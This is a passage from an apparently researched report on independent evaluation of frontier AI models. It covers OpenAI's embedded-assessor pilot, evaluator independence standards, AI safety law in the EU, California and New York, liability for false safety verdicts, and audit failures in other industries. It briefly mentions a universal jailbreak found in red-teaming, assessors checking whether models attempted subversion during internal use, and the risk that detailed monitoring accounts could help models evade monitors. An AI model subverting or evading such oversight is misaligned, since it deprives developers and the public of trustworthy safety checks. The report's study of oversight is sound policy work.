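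The November pilot gave assessors far less access than employees get. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

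OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling separate commitments under the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

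By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about whether the pilot matched even its own announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also said he was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" during the discussions. Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote that the access was not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

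The two sides may partly be talking about different stages of Apollo's work, since Chen referred to "initial" access and OpenAI's announcement had divided the work into two stages. But the resources OpenAI listed for the first stage already included several kinds of models, evaluation results, monitoring systems and behaviour the monitors had flagged. Seeing one part of one model's training could help Apollo judge whether training encourages subversion, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo needs records of that use to find out.

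The quarrel is also some evidence of Apollo's independence. Apollo criticised its host while still negotiating, which an evaluator concerned mainly with being invited back would have avoided.

### Conversations with employees

Interviews matter because an evaluator cannot request a document it has never heard of. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". In the pilot, OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom Apollo may have substantive conversations. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

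Under a second rule, Apollo may publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (OpenAI calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not disclose what the engineer said about the monitor.

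The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. It works less well for claims about events that left no record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore a warning. Only the company can confirm those claims, and it may have the strongest reason not to.

Employees take risks in these conversations too. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, and they denied the accusation. Whether or not the accusation is true, such a dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. A list of employees approved to speak to evaluators may help the people on it, because they can show that they had permission, but it doesn't protect an unlisted employee who knows about a problem that the approved employees have missed.

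### Reasons for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions protect its business, but if faster AI research is dangerous, they also serve safety. Transcripts can contain customers' data, and a detailed account of a monitoring system could help people or models get around it. Wider access also creates more chances for someone to steal or tamper with a model. This is a practical worry, since forum members reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's permissions.

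Evaluators largely accept these reasons. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and "very reasonable" for them to check reports for accidental disclosures. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies would probably have shared less without this right of approval.

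The most informative evidence is often the most confidential. In an assessment of how fast a company is improving its models, for example, the best evidence concerns the methods behind the improvement, which a rival would want to copy. A developer acting in good faith will therefore tend to remove the strongest evidence and leave the weakest. The public cannot distinguish this from bad faith, because a developer acting in bad faith could make the same redactions and give the same reason.

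Having evaluators work on site, on the developer's own devices, reduces the risk of data leaks. This weakens the case for restricting what evaluators may see, but does little to settle what they may publish. A second reader who has the full text can help with that. OpenAI's board committee will get Transluce's unredacted report and could notice if the redactions had changed its meaning, although the committee belongs to the foundation of the company being assessed.

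### The open letter and AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms in advance so that each doesn't have to negotiate alone. On September 18, 2026, between Altman's promise and the pilots, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, all in a personal capacity.

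The letter sets out five minimum conditions for developers and embedded evaluators:

- Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
- Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
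- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can speak to relevant staff one to one.

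OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions. It has four assessors with different specialties, and Transluce has editorial control and a direct route to the board committee. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, a much wider category than critical interests, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is even more restrictive. The pilot also doesn't meet the access condition. Steinhardt signed the letter in September, and in November his organisation accepted terms that it acknowledged fell short. Accepting them may well have been the right decision, because refusing would have left OpenAI's tests without this review, but it shows how little bargaining power evaluators have while participation is voluntary.

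The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of the terms companies should adopt. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist on the evaluator's independence and working conditions. METR used AEF-1 in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of the OpenAI pilot. Readers can compare completed checklists across reports, but how useful the answers are depends on the checklist's questions.

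### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks many of the questions are too narrow. He had already criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, foundations and staff who move between companies and evaluators. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he then reviewed the standard and concluded that it was full of loopholes.

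Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is to AEF-1's question about jobs, which asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. He says one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No". He also found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

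Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of that question. AEF-1 also has a general requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This is broad enough to cover job talks, but it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. METR seems to have followed the broader requirement in the Anthropic case, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. None of his examples shows that anyone slanted a finding, but readers who relied on the checklist alone would have missed ties that most journals would want to know about.

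The second objection is about competitors. AEF-1 bars the "system provider", the company under evaluation, from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but the clause does not mention control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement because of it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's open letter is stricter on this point than its AEF-1 standard, because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company. A minority investment without control might satisfy both.

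He also objects that donors who fund evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The control clause doesn't cover these donors because it concerns the system provider, and METR's ban on donations from developers' employees wouldn't exclude an outside philanthropist with a large shareholding. Even if such a donor never tried to influence a report, the evaluator's staff would know that a damaging finding might hurt the donor's investment. Relatives' shareholdings raise a similar problem. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing the company, and argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch this.

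Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. Barring them for four years because of their past employment might leave evaluators with less expertise than the developers they assess. Requiring disclosure would have few drawbacks, and the Forum could do it by adding a few words to its question about employment. The open letter acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluation effective.

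Bak-Coleman's remaining objection, that hopes of future access can influence a current evaluation, is harder to address with a checklist. The open letter calls for secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but an evaluator could have both and still not be invited back. As long as developers choose who gets access, an evaluator can disclose this pressure but cannot remove it.

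## Who signs the safety verdict, and who can hold them to it?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to verify its final safeguards. In six hours of expert red-teaming, the institute had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. As Transformer pointed out, companies have no obligation to listen to the organisations that test their models. American and European law has changed a good deal since then, but most of the changes make developers explain their verdicts, and few give anyone else a say in them.

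### Who decides inside the company

Each of the three leading developers has published a framework that sets out who decides, though the companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee who oversees the policy. They report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can elect a majority of the directors.

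Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about who decides. If a model has reached a listed level of dangerous ability, an "appropriate" corporate governance body must approve its safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind has named several internal councils that might give this approval, but readers of the framework can't tell which one approved a particular model or who sat on it.

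A system card normally appears under the company's name alone, so readers have to look in a separate policy to find out who was supposed to approve the verdict, and even there they find only a job title. Thompson wanted to judge officials by what each had known and done. To apply that test to OpenAI, an outsider would need to know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether the leadership followed the advice.

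### What outside evaluators endorse

Outside evaluators generally vouch for their own findings and leave the verdict to the developer, as METR did in its footnote to the Fable 5.1 card. Developers describe the relationship similarly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which third parties can "complement and support".

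METR came closest to an endorsement when it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but it reviewed only the section of Anthropic's risk report on automated research.

Outside tests also make up a minority of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, a little over two per card. The count covers only what developers chose to disclose, and one long outside investigation may be worth more than ten quick internal tests. Still, an evaluator who contributed one or two results to a card can hardly vouch for the card's conclusion.

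*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to these regimes as a whole because they reverse the burden of proof. A developer may go ahead unless somebody else shows that a specific model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that the model is safe. That is a fair description of voluntary testing, but the essay directs much of its criticism at the evaluators, who have little power to change the regime while developers control their access.

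### Do developers act on the findings?

An evaluator without a vote could still have influence if developers fixed the problems it reported. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers do this. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models.

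The researchers classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a company response that was specific and in proportion to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

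They found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings, or 86%. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure would include a company that read a report, quietly retrained its model and never mentioned the report, so it does not show that developers ignored 86% of the problems. Such silence seems to be common, since even the contracted red-teamers whom Singh and colleagues interviewed rarely heard what had become of their findings. Several reports may also describe the same weakness, so one company's silence could be counted more than once. The study is better evidence about accountability than about safety, because outsiders usually had no way to confirm that a developer had fixed a problem, and a developer that decided a problem was not worth fixing usually did not have to explain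 why in public.

### European rules on delegated assessment

In the European Union, some products need approval before sale from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check them. Under Article 33 of the EU AI Act, a notified body that subcontracts part of an assessment takes full responsibility for the subcontractor's work. It must make sure the subcontractor meets the same competence and independence requirements, and tell the authority about the arrangement. It can subcontract only if the provider of the AI system agrees, and it must keep the records for five years after the subcontract ends.

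If a notified body pays a laboratory to test an AI system in a medical device and the laboratory uses a faulty rubric, the notified body is still responsible for the certificate it issues. The authority can also ask the notified body for documents showing how it vetted the laboratory, but nobody can currently demand such documents from a developer that hires a red-teaming firm.

But Article 33 covers only high-risk AI systems that need a third-party assessment. These are mainly certain biometric systems and AI components of products that already require third-party assessment, such as medical devices and some machinery. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT do not go through notified bodies.

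The article is the clearest rule about who answers for a subcontractor's mistake, but it has had little to apply to so far. It took effect on August 2, 2025, ahead of the requirements that notified bodies will check. The Act originally scheduled those requirements for August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and both the Council and the Parliament backed those dates in 2026.

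General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and test them adversarially, but the Act doesn't specify who does the testing. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance that the Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such models in addition to their own staff. They are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A company that goes without an external evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

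The signatory still makes that decision and sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta declined.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. In March 2026 it published draft rules for these evaluations. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) reviews them for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The draft rules would let the Commission demand model weights and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. Transluce and Apollo could not get such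 access by negotiation.

Uuk found the draft weaker on independence. It considers evaluators' ties to the industry over the previous 12 months, whereas the European Medicines Agency looks back three years and the European Food Safety Authority five. Experts would not have to declare conflicts of interest, and the Commission would not have to publish any results. Uuk recommended public declarations, published summaries, and a 12-month ban on evaluators joining a developer after an assessment. He also proposed letting people move freely from developers to evaluation work until August 2028, because qualified candidates are so scarce.

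### What California and New York make developers disclose

Policymakers increasingly rely on AI evaluators, "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", as CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) put it. California has gone furthest in writing evaluators into law, but it began with disclosure rules.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. They can redact trade secrets and information whose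 disclosure would endanger security.

A developer could probably satisfy the requirement about evaluators in a few sentences. The law does not require disclosure of evaluators' contract terms or the findings they disputed, and it does not require an officer or an evaluator to attest that the model is safe.

The law does penalise false verdicts in some cases. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case, and only against the developer. Suppose a system card reported no dangerous findings because the grader had missed them all. The developer would have a good defence if it had validated the grader properly, and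 a much weaker one if its staff knew that the grader's error rates came from an older model.

California lawmakers had considered stronger rules. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have restricted the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

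*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this arrangement as a way to gather evidence before regulators commit to detailed rules for a fast-changing technology. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report also acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, the state checks little of what companies disclose and mostly takes them at their word.

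New York took a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts a standard for judging the verdict itself. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of the text with disclosure duties close to California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and reports on new models, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

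In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as voluntary. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the verification organisations' expertise, methods and independence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

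It is still uncertain what an independent verification organisation would sign. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a public statement of each assessment's limits and overall result, which would be closer to an outside verdict than anything in current system cards.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection when injured people sued them, so a carelessly issued certificate could have made it harder for victims to recover damages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, and that both the state's chamber of commerce and its consumer attorneys opposed the bill. McNerney's office doesn't list any liability protection for developers among the functions of the law as passed.

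### The White House Accord and federal bills

The federal government has relied on promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Accord includes independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

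The Accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that the six companies then accepted (with SpaceX now in place of xAI):

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
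| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Awkwardly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments are voluntary, and the White House task force that negotiated the dates has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. If an auditor finds that a company has broken its own standards, the Accord's remedy seems to be a meeting of that company's board committee.

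It is also unclear who will do the auditing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told her that he joined after the investigation had ended. The alternatives include contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients and may have commercial ties of its own. A White House official told Curi that worried companies "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models", which leaves the safety verdict with the companies.

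Rubio-Licht (2026) noted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI has also said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments to a patchwork of state laws.

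Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

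If evaluators were licensed, a regulator could revoke a careless evaluator's licence. Without licences, that evaluator risks mainly its reputation and its contracts, and the developers that award the contracts may not object to careless work that makes their models look safe. There is still a reasonable case against licences. The field is small and its methods change quickly, so a licensing office might shut out good evaluators or approve outdated tests.

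### Who could sue over a false verdict?

Private lawsuits can proceed even if a regulator is unwilling to act. The table returns to the firm whose clumsy prompts failed to reveal that a model would help a poisoner, and assumes that an automated grader had passed the transcripts. It lists the most likely claims under American law and some questions that no court appears to have decided.

| Defendant | Likeliest claimants | Main obstacles | Undecided |
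|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Victims, business customers, investors | Causation for victims; reliance and contract terms for customers | Whether careful outside testing shows that a release was reasonable |
| Outside evaluator | The developer, victims, people who relied on its report | Duty and reliance | Whether an evaluator owes a duty of care to people whom the model harms |
| Vendor of the grader | The developer or evaluator that used it | Disclaimers and causation | Whether a vendor is liable for a safety verdict based on its model's scores |

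The victim's best claim is against the developer. In California, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care", and the victim would not need to have read the system card. The false verdict would matter mainly as evidence. The developer could cite its outside testing as proof of care, and the victim's lawyers could demand the transcripts to look for warnings the developer missed or ignored. A court can compel the developer to produce these records, which no voluntary evaluator can do.

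The hard part is proving causation. The developer will argue that the poisoner's crime caused the death and that the same information was available elsewhere. But AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording might also stop an evaluator from blaming its automated grader, but that reading is untested.

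A victim could also argue that the model was a defective product, which can remove the need to prove carelessness. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. The rules will be clearer in Europe, where a new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. An evaluator that supplies only an opinion is probably not a manufacturer under the directive.

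Customers and investors who lost money would have to show that they relied on the verdict. A bank that bought access to the model would need evidence that the safety claims influenced its decision, and its contract with the developer probably disclaims warranties and caps damages. Investors in a listed company can sue over false statements, but they must show that the company knew or recklessly disregarded the truth. They would also have trouble holding an evaluator liable for work that appeared in a system card, because the US Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that only the party with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it in such suits. The developer almost certainly has that authority over a system card.

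An evaluator's duties to outsiders are less certain. American courts often consult the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, which treats physical harm and financial loss separately. For physical harm, someone who takes on a service needed to protect other people can be liable to them for doing it carelessly. The victim must show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty the client owed, or that somebody relied on the work. For financial loss, the *Restatement* generally limits liability for careless information to the people or limited group the supplier meant to guide. Courts have applied such principles to certifiers in other industries, with mixed results.

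The red-teaming firm would reply that it agreed to write prompts and never took over the developer's duty to release a safe model. A firm that had declared the model safe would find this harder to argue, so METR's careful footnotes help protect it legally as well as inform its readers. A contract disclaimer does not bind a poisoning victim who never agreed to it, but when an evaluator says publicly what it did not check, it is harder for anyone to claim that they reasonably relied on it to check those things. Evaluators that gave broad assurances would take on the most legal risk, which may be one reason so few do.

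The victim would also have to show that a better test would have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, where the red-teamers, the grader and the developer's staff have success rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the developer fails to report the danger 56.8% of the time. The red-teamers account for 70% of those failures (0.4 ÷ 0.568), the grader for 21% and the staff for 8%. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so on these figures alone only the claim against the red-teamers would succeed on this point. Transcripts could change that if they showed that the red-teamers had obtained the dangerous answer and the grader had marked it safe. But a miss is not necessarily negligent, and the victim would still have to prove that the developer would have acted on a correct finding. An evaluator's lawyers could cite the Belfer Center's 86% figure to dispute that, and the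 victim's lawyers would answer that the study counted only public responses.

The company that supplied the grader is the hardest to hold accountable. Its terms of service probably warn that outputs may be wrong, and it can argue that the customer wrote the rubric, chose the threshold and should have checked the error rates. If the grader was an open-weight model, its licence probably disclaims all warranties, and the supplier may not know that anyone used it for safety testing. When a developer grades its model with another of its own models, as Anthropic often does, there is no separate vendor to sue.

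## What happened when other industries subcontracted their audits?

Courts have not yet decided what an AI evaluator owes to the people a model harms, but they have considered what food auditors and product certifiers owe to the public. Five failures in other industries also show how information about a problem can fail to get from the inspector to the person who relies on the result. Investigators studied these audits closely because people died or a scandal broke, so the cases cannot show how often delegated audits fail.

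### The Jensen Farms listeria outbreak

In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado infected 147 people with the bacterium listeria. Thirty-three of them died, according to the final count in CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2011). The farm had done very well in an audit a few weeks earlier.

Most large retailers required growers to get outside audits, and one supplied a list of about ten acceptable firms. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), Jensen Farms picked Primus Labs from this list. Primus hired a smaller company, Bio Food Safety, whose auditor spent about four hours at the packing plant on July 25, 2011, and gave it a score of 96%, a "superior" rating.

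The auditor wrote on the front page of his report that the farm put no antimicrobial solution in the water it used to wash the melons, which may have been the most serious problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later named this as a probable cause of the contamination, along with newly installed processing equipment. But Primus's policy let the auditor penalise only breaches of FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance on melons. Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, told congressional staff that "guidelines are opinions" whereas "regulations are law". The auditor therefore deducted no points for the lack of antimicrobial solution.

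Anyone who read the front page could have seen the problem, but buyers seem to have relied on the grade. Executives at the distributor, Frontera Produce, could not recall a buyer asking a grower to fix anything after a passing audit. About 98% of Primus's audits from 2008 to 2010 ended in a pass. Buyers could learn little from such a common result, though it doesn't prove the auditors were lenient, since growers can prepare for an audit.

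The auditor also seems to have missed problems. Marler, in *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, quotes both inspections. The auditor gave ten out of ten for floors in good condition with no standing water. Two months later, the FDA found that the building's design let water pool near equipment and walkways. Marler represented many of the victims, so he had reason to choose the worst examples, but the building's design probably hadn't changed much in two months.

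Bio Food Safety was not entirely independent either. Walzel had consulted for the farm before he audited it in 2010. The owners said that after the 2010 audit he advised them to consider replacing their cooling equipment, and they bought a second-hand machine designed for potatoes. It was hard to clean, and the FDA later found listeria on it. Walzel told the committee's staff that he did not remember whether he had given any advice.

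A federal judge sentenced the two owners to five years' probation and ordered each to pay $150,000 in restitution, according to *Statements Regarding The Sentencing Of Eric And Ryan Jensen* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado. Victims and their families also sued Primus, which replied that it had no contract with the people who ate the melons and owed them no duty. Judges disagreed on whether it did. Natural Products Insider reported that a federal judge in Wyoming dismissed a claim because nothing in the complaint suggested that Primus controlled whether the melons went on sale.

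In *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al* (2014), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana let a similar claim proceed. He applied the *Restatement of Torts* rule on careless services that lead to physical harm. He noted that most courts that had applied this rule to Primus had also let the claims proceed, and that the Wyoming judge had not mentioned the rule. At this stage the judges had to assume that the victims' allegations were true, so none of them decided whether Primus had been careless.

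PrimusLabs (2015) announced that it had settled all the civil cases before any trial began, so no trial court decided them. Victims had earlier received $3.8 million for claims against the farm, Bio Food Safety and an equipment company. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that in March 2015 a Denver judge approved confidential settlements for the families of 30 of the dead, involving the farm, the distributor and the retailers Kroger and Walmart.

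### The Ali Enterprises factory fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety.

Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* describes how the factory got its certificate. Social Accountability International (SAI) created the standard, and a related organisation, SAAS, accredited the companies that certified factories. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate but never visited the factory. It left the inspection to a local firm, RI&CA, which SAAS had not accredited. Clean Clothes Campaign negotiated and campaigned for the families, so it is not a neutral source, but much of its account rests on the companies' public statements.

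A federal inquiry found that the factory had no fire alarms, that the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and that the owners had illegally built a wooden mezzanine. RINA defended its audit in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, arguing that the factory had met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since.

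Workers offered another explanation. One told Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on days auditors came. Survivors told reporters that they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs. If so, RI&CA may have accurately reported what it saw and heard during inspections, but not the factory's usual conditions.

More inspections of the same sort did not help. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main known customer, said in its statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent third party had audited the building four times, until no fire safety findings were left. Four audits that a factory can prepare for in the same way provide much less assurance than four that are independent of each other, just as a second automated grader adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes.

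After the fire, Social Accountability International (SAI) and SAAS said RINA was "solely responsible for decisions at that facility", and RINA blamed the government for not following up on inspections. According to SAI's *Q & A*, SAAS first learned of the certificate from RINA the day after the fire. By December, SAAS had banned certifiers from subcontracting audits in Pakistan.

After years of campaigning, KiK paid about $5.9 million towards relief and pensions for the families. Clean Clothes Campaign reported that, as of 2018, SAI, SAAS and RINA had paid the families nothing. A coalition of campaign groups filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian government that year. A German court dismissed a lawsuit against KiK in 2019 because the claimants had missed the deadline under Pakistani law. In 2020 a court in Karachi found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. Even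 so, the fire killed as many workers as it did because they could not get out.

### Symantec's web certificates

When someone visits a secure website, the browser looks for a certificate confirming that the site belongs to the address being visited. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking who controls the address. If it issues one to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate a bank's website. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust, and until 2017 they trusted Symantec.

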